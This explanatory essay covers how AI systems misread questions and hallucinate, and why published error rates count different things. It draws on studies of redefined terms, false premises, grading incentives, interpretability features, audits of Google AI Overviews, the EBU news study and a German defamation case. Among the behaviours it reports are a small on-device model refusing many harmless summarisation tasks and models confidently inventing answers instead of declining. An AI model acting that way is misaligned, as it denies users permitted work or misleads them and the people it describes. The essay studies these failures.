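When someone looks up a word, a system can treat it as an instruction, as Google's AI Overviews did with "disregard". A language model receives instructions, questions and documents as one sequence of tokens. Markers usually separate them, but the word itself is the same whether the person wants it defined or obeyed.

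A system can also pick the wrong sense of a word. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of "tank", which in many gaming communities means a player who takes hits to protect the group. If a player asked how to choose a good tank, an answer about armoured vehicles could be accurate but useless.

Names cause similar trouble because people and places share them. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a test of how well a panel of models recognised names. Some models often replied that they didn't know the name, while others always wrote a confident-looking biography. The test gave no credit for a biography of the wrong person.

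Sometimes the system accepts a false premise, as when Google's AI explained the invented saying "You can't lick a badger twice." The system may understand exactly what the person wants, so this is not always a misreading in the strict sense.

Dropping a condition makes a question easier to answer. "Festivals celebrated only in England" has few good answers, while "festivals" has thousands, so a model that drops the condition can easily find something true to write. Models made many such omissions in the FAITHQA tests.

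Finally, a system that searches the web can lose the intended meaning when it rewrites the query, as in the search for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". Even a sensible search can return documents on the right topic that don't answer the question, as Furze points out. In Wu and Xiao's tests of retrieval on commercial contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages returned included the definition needed to interpret them. Without that definition, the model had a relevant clause to work from but not the meaning of its key term.

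### Two chances multiplied

A small calculation shows how confidence can survive a misreading. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a description of how any real system works:

P(right answer) = R × A

R is the chance that the system reads the question as the person meant it. A is the chance that its answer is right, given that reading. The formula assumes that an answer to the wrong reading is never right. This is a simplification, because "yes" is the correct answer to "Does Georgia have a coast?" whether the system reads "Georgia" as the country or the US state.

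Suppose a system picks the intended Georgia 60% of the time and almost always gets the capital right for whichever Georgia it picks. If it reports only A, its confidence in the answer given its reading of the question, it will sound much surer than it should. The table compares this with a clear question about an obscure fact.

| Question | R | A | Chance of a right answer | Confidence if the system reports only A |
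|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | 60% | 99% | 59% | 99% |
| What year did a little-known bridge open? | 99% | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| What is the capital of the country of Georgia? | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The system is as likely to be wrong about the first capital as about the bridge, but a user who sees the two confidence figures will probably check only the bridge.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose 1,000 people ask who won Euro 2024, 950 meaning football and 50 meaning handball, and the system always answers about football with 98% confidence. If it is right for 98% of the football fans, it gives 931 right answers, or about 93% of the total. The gap of about five percentage points between confidence and accuracy may seem small, even though all 50 handball fans get the wrong answer.

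A system's confidence can reflect uncertainty about what a question means. If a model is asked for the capital of Georgia and gives "Atlanta" a probability of 60% and "Tbilisi" 40%, those numbers reflect its uncertainty about which Georgia the user means. That uncertainty can disappear once the system settles on one reading, for instance by searching for pages about the US state. The model's probabilities then depend on those pages, and "Atlanta" may get 99%.

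Repeated sampling can reveal the ambiguity if the system makes a new choice of reading each time, but not if it always chooses the same one. Wu and Xiao's experiments help show how often that happens, because they varied whether the model had the information it needed to interpret a word.

### Familiar words with special definitions

One contract that Wu and Xiao used defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause says that the distributor must report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, the distributor doesn't have to report someone who uses a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it saw only the reporting clause, and right when it also saw the definition.

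The clause doesn't indicate the narrow meaning because its writer expected readers to know the contract's definitions. A careful person who saw only that clause might well make the same mistake.

Wu and Xiao used language models to draft many four-option multiple-choice questions of this kind, then had models answer each one with and without a definition. The questions came from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange, and an artificial vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. For the artificial vocabulary, they decided in advance whether each term would be a common word with a new meaning, an invented word, or a common word with its usual meaning.

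The researchers also checked whether the models could follow a new definition when given one. On 1,244 questions written by people, GPT-5.6-terra used the new definition 95.0% of the time, and GPT-6-astra, another OpenAI model, used it 99.8% of the time. When the researchers removed the definition, both models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed the new definition on only 63.0% of the questions.

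The table gives the results for the artificial vocabulary when the models had no definitions. The repeated errors come from a larger set of questions than the error rates do. The last column gives the AUROC for DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer came with lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

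| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash errors | GPT-6-astra errors | DeepSeek errors repeated in all ten samples | How well DeepSeek's confidence flagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% | 74 of 168 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% | 12 of 40 | 0.72 |
| Common word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% | 7 of 21 | 0.64 |

The model likely makes more errors on redefined words because it uses their usual meanings. Rarity doesn't explain these error rates, since the invented words were the rarest but caused fewer errors than the redefined ones.

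Asking a model the same question again often fails to expose an error. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 questions by always choosing the most probable token, and got 229 wrong. It then answered each question ten more times with random sampling. For 93 of the 229 errors, all ten answers repeated the same wrong option. A majority vote of the ten was still wrong in 142 cases. Repetition doesn't prove that the model misread the question, though, because a third of the errors made when words had their usual meaning also repeated every time.

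The confidence scores fit the two-factor illustration fairly well. For redefined words, stated confidence was no better than chance at flagging errors, and disagreement among the ten answers was only slightly better, at 0.56. For invented words, stated confidence was a useful but imperfect warning. A model has some reason for low confidence when a word is new to it, but a redefined word already has a familiar meaning, and the model's answer may be quite reasonable under that meaning.

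A second model wasn't an independent check either. DeepSeek V4 Flash also made 78% of GPT-6-astra's errors on the questions given to both. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 29%. Two models that learned the usual meaning of a word can easily agree on the wrong answer.

Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its confidence in its own answers. Without definitions, Jev's confidence scored 0.64 at flagging its errors on both the artificial vocabulary and the contracts. With definitions, it scored 0.82 and 0.87. The illustration predicts this increase, because a definition settles most of the doubt about R and leaves confidence to reflect A. But the definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the confidence itself may not have improved.

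### What a definition repaired

On the 761 artificial questions, the source definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%, correcting 209 errors and introducing six. A short explanation that a model had drafted from the source raised accuracy to 94.9%.

The researchers also had DeepSeek explain each term from its own knowledge before answering. Accuracy rose only slightly, to 70.8%, because the explanations corrected 86 errors but introduced 79. If a model doesn't know a term's local meaning, its explanation can repeat the wrong one, so thinking first may not help it catch its own misreading.

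Some of the improvement might have come from definitions that shared words with the correct option, so Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where a check found no such overlap. The source definition still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54.4%.

Real contracts were harder. Across 1,500 contract questions, definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 errors but introducing 83. About half of the original errors remained. Some contract definitions depend on other parts of the document, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. In a separate set of 671 contract questions tied more closely to the definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. So definitions can work very well in contracts, but only when they contain the information needed to answer the question.

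Some of the questions were also faulty. An author reviewed 27 of them, deliberately including many that two checking models had disagreed about, and judged 14 to be invalid or not sufficiently supported by the source. Removing those 14 left the count of repeated errors at 93 of 229 and hardly changed the other results the researchers rechecked. However, nobody has reviewed most of the remaining answers.

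The models in these experiments also could not ask for clarification, decline to answer or search the full document. The experiments show that a missing definition can cause stable, confident errors, but not how often this happens to ordinary users.

### Questions with a false premise

In an August 2026 audit, the false-premise errors were easier to expose by asking again. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the language model that Apple lets outside developers use in their apps. The model has roughly three billion parameters and runs on the user's Apple device, often with no other system checking its answers.

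Researchers asked a language model 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. They counted a response as correct if it declined to answer or challenged the premise. The model did this for 30.9% of the questions. For the other 69.1%, it gave a substantive answer and rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100.

The model refused to summarise 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, and Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference to those refusals. Yet it declined only 0.7% of 150 comparison questions that did have answers. It was too cautious on one task and not cautious enough on another, so making it more or less willing to answer everything would fix one problem and worsen the other.

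Three other small models gave confident answers to fewer of the false-premise questions: 26.4% for Google's Gemma, 12.7% for Meta's Llama and 7.3% for Mistral's Ministral. The comparison isn't exact because these three models ran on remote servers with different software. Still, such large differences suggest that a small model doesn't have to accept most false premises.

The confidence ratings from Apple's model were also of little use on ordinary factual questions. They averaged 98.8 out of 100 and scored 0.47 at separating right answers from wrong ones. In terms of the illustration, they reflected neither R nor A. A system can sound sure after a misreading because it has a good answer to the wrong question, but this model gave high ratings to nearly all its answers.

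The wording of a confident answer also did little to show whether it was right. Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 confident answers and measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability and hedging. A program that used all 15 to guess which answers were right scored 0.55, barely better than chance.

Repeated sampling did reduce the rate of confident answers to false premises, from 75% to 3%. (The starting rate was slightly higher than in the main test.) The researchers collected several answers to each question and withheld a reply if the answers disagreed. Accuracy on the questions that the system still answered rose from 43% to 83%. The method required more computing and left more questions unanswered.

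This doesn't contradict Wu and Xiao's result, because the errors are different. A model that makes up details about a nonexistent thing has no fact to return to, so it may make up different details next time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such inconsistency as typical of answers a model gives without enough knowledge. A model that takes "Trademarks" in its usual sense has a stable meaning to work from, so it can give the same wrong answer every time.

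The audit is therefore mostly evidence about missing knowledge, including not knowing that something doesn't exist. It is weaker evidence about clear, sensible questions that the model misreads. Repeated sampling would probably catch a larger share of invented answers than of misreadings.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues explain why missing knowledge leads to errors in the first place. Their result about birthdays depends on the "singleton rate", s, which is the share of training examples that contain the only answer to a particular question. If the training text has N examples, then with at least 99% probability

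error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ again measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from the training text. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The error rate is then at least about 18% minus δ.

The number of facts a model has seen only once can predict its errors on facts it hasn't seen at all. This idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear only once in a large sample of text, many more are probably missing from it, and the model has to guess those.

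In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models, by contrast, rarely hallucinate the capitals of countries, because training text mentions them so often. A model that answers "Atlanta" to the traveller has very likely seen "Tbilisi" many times too, so the birthday theorem gives no reason to expect its mistake.

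The 2025 paper explicitly excludes such cases from its definition of error. In its example, someone asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The definition depends only on the question and the answer, and those alone don't show that the model misunderstood.

More training text would also help with the two problems differently. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala weakens as the training text grows, which leaves open the possibility that enough text could eliminate the kind of hallucination they studied. More text might also help a model learn which Georgia people usually mean, but the model still couldn't determine which one this traveller means if the question gives no clue.

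### Grades that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues also argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, and this applies to misreadings as well. Of the ten influential tests of language models they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions that response could still score below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

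The 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined to answer much more often and made far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it.

The same problem can discourage developers from adopting a fix. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. Most people would probably accept that trade for questions that matter, but it would lower the model's score in a ranking by accuracy.

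Such grading also gives no credit for asking what the person meant. Suppose a test includes "What is the capital of Georgia?" and there is a 60% chance that the question's writer meant the US state. A model that answers "Atlanta" scores 0.6 points on average. One that asks "Do you mean the country or the US state?" scores zero, even though that response is more sensible. Tuning a model for such tests therefore encourages it to choose the most likely reading and answer at once. This argument extends Kalai and colleagues' reasoning to misread questions, and they don't test it directly.

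They do give an example in which a request for context would have been reasonable. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Claude gave the name of an investment fund and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT noted that the meaning could depend on context, but offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. All three answers were wrong, and ChatGPT's reply shows that a model can recognise that a question is unclear and still make up an answer.

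The grading argument shows that developers have a reason to favour guessing, but not how much that reason affects any model's behaviour, so it is a limited explanation of particular errors. Google's AI Overview for "disregard", for example, doesn't look like an attempt to get a dictionary question right. As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests score wrong answers and stating the scoring rule in the question.

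### How recognising a name can lead to an answer

Training also teaches models to decline some questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how this works inside one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for "features", which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They traced connections between features in a simplified copy of the model, then strengthened or weakened the features in the real model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

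When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active. These seem to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them.

When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When they artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

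A hallucination can apparently start when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact it is asked for. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, and the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, it declined to name one. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

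The experiment concerns missing knowledge rather than a misread question, since the model identified the right Karpathy. It also covers only a few examples in one model. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than they normally vary to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

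### Later tests of the mechanism

The Anthropic work builds on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features in other models. Changing those features could make a model decline questions about familiar people and things, or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether such features matter at their normal strength in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that Ferrando and colleagues had studied. Strongly boosting the "unknown" feature made the model decline 79% of 400 questions about unfamiliar names, up from 33%, which reproduced the earlier finding.

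They then set the feature to a high value within its natural range on another 400 questions, which raised the share of declined questions by only 1.5 percentage points. That increase could easily be chance. They also copied the feature's value from a question about an unfamiliar name into a matching question about a familiar one. This accounted for only about 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined, and the effect could also be chance.

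A feature can therefore change a model's behavior in an experiment but have little effect in ordinary use. This weakens the case for a simple switch that turns "I can't answer" on and off, though it doesn't refute the Anthropic result, which involved groups of features in a different model. When Che and Li tested a broader signal of familiarity in Llama 3.1 8B, copying it reproduced 89% of the difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. The model could therefore decline without the signal, even though the signal was nearly enough to make it decline.

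One of their experiments is closer to the problem of identifying what a question is about. They asked about the same item by a common name and by a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common names. Copying all of the model's internal activity at one point from the common-name question to the rare-name question recovered nearly all of that gain, while copying only the "known" feature recovered none. So that single feature didn't carry whatever helped the model connect a name with its facts.

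Recognising a name and knowing facts about it also seem to develop separately. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that even small models could tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but how many facts they knew depended much more on their size. Recognition can still help a model decline to answer. In a comparison with Gemma 4 12B, the model declined every time it was asked about 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 obscure real ones, but only 7 of 42 well-known ones.

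None of these experiments tests what happens when someone asks about an obscure person who shares a famous person's name. If recognizing a name does help suppress "I can't answer", the famous name could lead the model to answer when it should decline or ask who the user meant. It might then give a correct biography of the famous person, with no gap in its knowledge that would make it less likely to answer.

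## How often do these errors happen, and what do the published rates count?

Oumi, a company whose products include a model for checking claims, examined 1,609 of Google's AI Overviews in early 2026. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that about 9% of them gave the wrong answer, and about 61% either gave the wrong answer or included at least one claim that their sources didn't support. A third of all the claims in the overviews lacked support.

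Someone could quote any of these figures as the error rate for the same overviews. A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which errors it counts, whether it is a share of answers or of claims, and what the checkers compared those answers or claims with.

### One hundred answers, three rates

Suppose a company checks 100 answers from its AI search tool and sorts them as in this made-up table.

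| Number of answers | What is wrong | False claim? | Claim missing from the cited pages? | Wrong question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | Nothing | No | No | No |
| 3 | An invented meaning for a made-up idiom | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | A joke from a satirical page, repeated as fact | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | A true detail that no cited page mentions | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | A true, well-sourced answer to a question the person didn't ask | No | No | Yes |

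The rate is 5% if a hallucination is a false claim, 13% if it is a claim that the cited pages don't support, and 9% if it is an answer that is either false or irrelevant.

If the company stopped the tool from adding anything its sources don't contain, the second rate would fall to zero, but two people would still be told the joke as fact and four would still get an answer to the wrong question.

Counting claims instead of answers changes the figure again. If every answer contains ten claims, and each of the 13 unsupported answers contains one unsupported claim, the error rate drops from 13% of answers to 1.3% of claims.

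### Unsupported claims in AI Overviews

The largest of these studies, an audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, counts claims. They collected trending searches from Google's US trends page every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. They ran 55,393 searches from a server in Virginia, each in a fresh browser with no history, and got 7,583 overviews.

More than half of the searches were about sports, so the sample better represents what Americans were suddenly curious about that spring, such as the Oscars and a Moon mission, than the unusual questions people ask on an ordinary day.

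The researchers used Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, to split each overview into claims that make sense on their own. One short overview about the NFL draft became 13 claims, including the dates, the venues and three of the four television channels. The model then compared each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of 98,020 claims |
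|---|---|---|
| Clear | A direct statement of the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0% of claims. An overview contained 13 claims on average, so the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim was much higher, at about 58%.

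An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, which contradicted a cited page explaining that the spacecraft would only loop around it. Another said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its cited pages mentioned. Xu and colleagues didn't check whether that claim was true.

Some of the 11% also comes from the method, because the researchers couldn't collect posts and videos from social media. A claim that came from a cited YouTube video therefore looked unsupported. If such sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That is a very generous assumption, so the true rate is probably between 5.3% and 11%.

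Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category had support, mainly because the weather forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages.

Two people checked the model's work by hand and agreed with 98 of 100 sampled labels. The two labels they disagreed with were for claims that did have some support. The model missed about one fact in six when splitting the text into facts. The checkers used the same saved pages as the model, so their agreement doesn't show whether the missing social media posts would have changed any labels.

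A true answer to the wrong question would pass this audit. The model was given the search terms, but none of its five labels covers relevance, which FAITHQA's scoring method does assess. "Atlanta is the capital of the US state of Georgia" would be labeled "clear" if a cited page supported it, even if the person meant the country of Georgia.

A reply like the one to "disregard" would probably not be counted, because the researchers told the model to extract only specific facts that someone could check, and "Message ignored!" doesn't contain one. They left out 80 overviews that yielded no claims.

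Checking claims also doesn't show what an overview leaves out. Health claims were the best supported, with about 95% consistent with the cited pages. Yet according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of overviews about baby care and pregnancy found that the vast majority omitted basic medical safeguards.

### Right answers, weak sources

Oumi did its study for The New York Times, which first published the results in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi typed SimpleQA's short factual questions into Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. An older version of Gemini wrote the more complex overviews in October, and Google had upgraded to Gemini 3 by February. The overviews' accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

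Most of the errors the Times describes are small and specific. In answer to a question about when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages it cited, one gave no date, one was inexact and the third gave both years. In another case, the overview reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to a list of members that included him.

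GPT-5 checked whether each overview matched SimpleQA's stored answer. It graded only the answer, so an overview with the right year and an invented anecdote would count as correct. A second model, Oumi's own, checked whether the cited sources supported each claim in the overview, including the answer.

Google's spokesman said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. If SimpleQA's answer to a question is wrong, a correct overview is marked wrong. Webb replies that Google prefers a corrected set with about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions, and that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results on it.

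That answers the first complaint fairly well but not the second, because the corrected set has the same kind of questions. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult, and hardly anyone looks up the year of Yo-Yo Ma's induction. A 9% error rate on such questions is weak evidence of how often errors occur in searches for opening hours or film times.

The Times pointed out that the grader, itself an AI, can also make mistakes, and online commenters asked how its checks could prove anything. Oumi's staff did check samples by hand. In one sample of 25 accurate overviews, the support checker produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives. That result is reassuring, but the sample is small for a finding about thousands of claims.

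The Times applied the 9% error rate to Google's five trillion searches a year and reported "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour. The result is about 51 million, but only if every search produces an overview. In Xu and colleagues' sample, fewer than one search in seven did, which would reduce the number to about seven million. Both figures assume that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

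The article also reported that 37% of correct answers in October, and 56% in February, linked to pages that didn't fully support them. These percentages seem to come from a comparison of just 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. Webb describes them as shares of all the overviews in that comparison, including the wrong ones, which would make the shares of correct answers about 42% and 60%. The rise is large either way, so the links became less useful for checking the overviews even as the overviews became more accurate.

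Oumi found a third of claims unsupported and Xu and colleagues found a ninth, but their methods differed. They used different questions, and Oumi divided each overview into only about three claims. Oumi also applied a stricter standard. Google's links often point to a particular passage, and Oumi compared the claims with that passage, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A fact two paragraphs below the linked passage would count as unsupported in Oumi's study and supported in Xu's.

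If an overview gave a true answer to the wrong question, Oumi would normally count it as an error, because it wouldn't match the stored answer. But the test questions rarely check for this. For example, a question about the year a named person joined a named institution is hard to misread. The 91% is therefore almost no evidence of how well Google's system handles an ambiguous search.

### What journalists object to

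The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists, rather than models, then rated 2,709 answers.

Reviewers found a significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about news, and 81% had a problem when minor ones were included. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a significant problem as one that could materially mislead the user.

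The 45% covers much more than hallucinations, though news reports could easily present it as a hallucination rate. The most common fault was sourcing, with serious problems in 31% of answers, including some that gave no sources at all. Only 20% had significant problems with accuracy, and 14% lacked important context. An answer could be entirely accurate and still count toward the 45% because its link led to the wrong page.

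The error rate for direct quotations comes closer to measuring fabrication. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. For example, when the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity attributed a quotation to the city council that the journalists couldn't find anywhere. But the 12% also includes real quotations that an assistant had altered or attributed to the wrong speaker.

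The journalists also affected the results by telling the assistants to use material from the journalists' own organisations where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and it gave the assistants another way to fail. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for the other assistants, which raised the overall rate considerably.

The choice of questions also affected the rate. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

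The EBU study did penalise answers to the wrong question. A month after Portugal's legislative elections of May 2025, the public broadcaster RTP asked Copilot who had won, and Copilot described the 2024 election. Its answer may well have been true of that election, but the EBU classed it as a factual error caused by outdated information.

RTP also asked why NASA astronauts were stuck in space. Gemini replied that this was a misconception and that no astronauts were currently stranded. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of eight days, and had since come home. The journalists noted that the question was about the past, but Gemini had answered about the present. They also marked the reply as inaccurate because the story was not a misconception.

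The toolkit lists irrelevant answers as a failure to provide context, and describes fabricated facts, sources and links as hallucinations. So a true answer to the wrong question could count towards the 45% without counting as a hallucination.

These answers date from May and June 2025, so they are old evidence about current assistants. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% since its first study six months earlier. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

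*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a newer test of news answers, in which the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots challenged such falsehoods more often than the search engines did. This result is encouraging about false premises, but it can't show whether the 45% has gone up or down, because the test measured something else.

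### Scores for models that can decline

The assistants in the broadcasters' study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so it made little difference how the study treated refusals. The treatment of refusals matters a great deal in tests that encourage models to admit ignorance.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It measures whether models know facts and whether they recognise what they don't know. Their company, Artificial Analysis, publishes two scores besides plain accuracy:

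hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = % correct − % incorrect

The first formula leaves out every question the model got right. It gives the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

In the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Those scores imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered, so its hallucination rate must be around 57%. The published scores are rounded, so the real rate could be several points higher or lower. The model has the best accuracy on the list, but someone who read only "57%" might think it was wrong more than half the time.

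Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, which means that when it lacks the right answer, it nearly always declines to answer. This is valuable, but the rate doesn't measure how much the model knows. For example, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

It is harder to get a top net score by declining questions, because a model that declines every question scores zero and the best models score far above that. Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models hadn't changed.

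On this test, a true answer to the wrong question would presumably count as incorrect and lower the net score, while a request for clarification would presumably count as not attempted and leave it unchanged. This treats requests for clarification more favourably than the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticised, but it can still reward a guess. If there is a 60% chance that "Georgia" means the US state, answering "Atlanta" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, while asking scores 0.

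Companies also publish hallucination rates, which can be much harder to interpret. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its post gave the model's rate as 4.2%. Using archived copies, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the figure was 2% later that afternoon and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

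OpenAI said most such results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and the run. That reasonably explains a small change in a score of 80%, but a few points is about as large as a rate of 4.2%. The gap between the two models is more convincing, because Astra had a much lower rate than Sol in every version of the post.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test. The card doesn't give the number of questions. Without a fuller description, people outside OpenAI can't tell whether the 4.2% is a share of answers or of claims, or whether a true answer to the wrong question would count as a hallucination.

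## Why is the same error harmless in one setting and serious in another?

A hallucination rate counts every error equally, regardless of how much harm it does. Two answers can make the same error, giving facts about one subject to someone who asked about another, with very different consequences. A handball fan who asks about Euro 2024 and gets the football result loses a minute. In August 2026, a German doctor learned that Google's AI Mode was describing him as a convicted sex offender because it had attached the facts of another man's case to his name.

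How much such an error matters depends on how bad the result is if someone acts on the answer, whether they can tell it is wrong, whether anyone can undo the harm, how many people see the answer, and who is harmed. An error can be serious by one of these measures and minor by another. Many people saw the replies to "disregard", but nobody could mistake "Message ignored!" for a definition, and the dictionary links were further down the page. Hardly anyone would have searched for the doctor's name with the word that produced the false claims, but those who did were probably wondering whether to trust him.

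### One man's conviction under another man's name

The doctor had been a senior physician and professor at a German university hospital until the summer of 2026. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the result of a search for his name together with "Freistellung", the German word for releasing an employee from their duties. AI Mode wrote that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure settlement. None of this was true of him. The system had apparently confused him with another former senior employee of the same hospital, and the newspaper articles it linked to didn't name the doctor.

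Like the search about running with scissors, this one had a false premise, because it implied that the hospital had suspended the doctor. A system that accepts the premise will look for a suspension at that hospital, and there was one, involving another man. If AI Mode had named that man, its answer would have been irrelevant to the search but harmless to the doctor. Instead, it named the doctor and so made false claims about him, which almost any definition would count as hallucinations.

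According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, a colleague told the doctor about the answer on 28 August. He wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September didn't help either. On 24 September the Aachen Regional Court issued an interim order forbidding three versions of the text. The court found that Google could easily have checked the claims. It wrote that Google's own AI would have identified them as false if given the doctor's objections.

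Although less than four weeks is quick for a court case, the doctor needed a lawyer and a sworn statement to correct the error, whereas the handball fan only needs to add the word "handball".

### What people do with the answer

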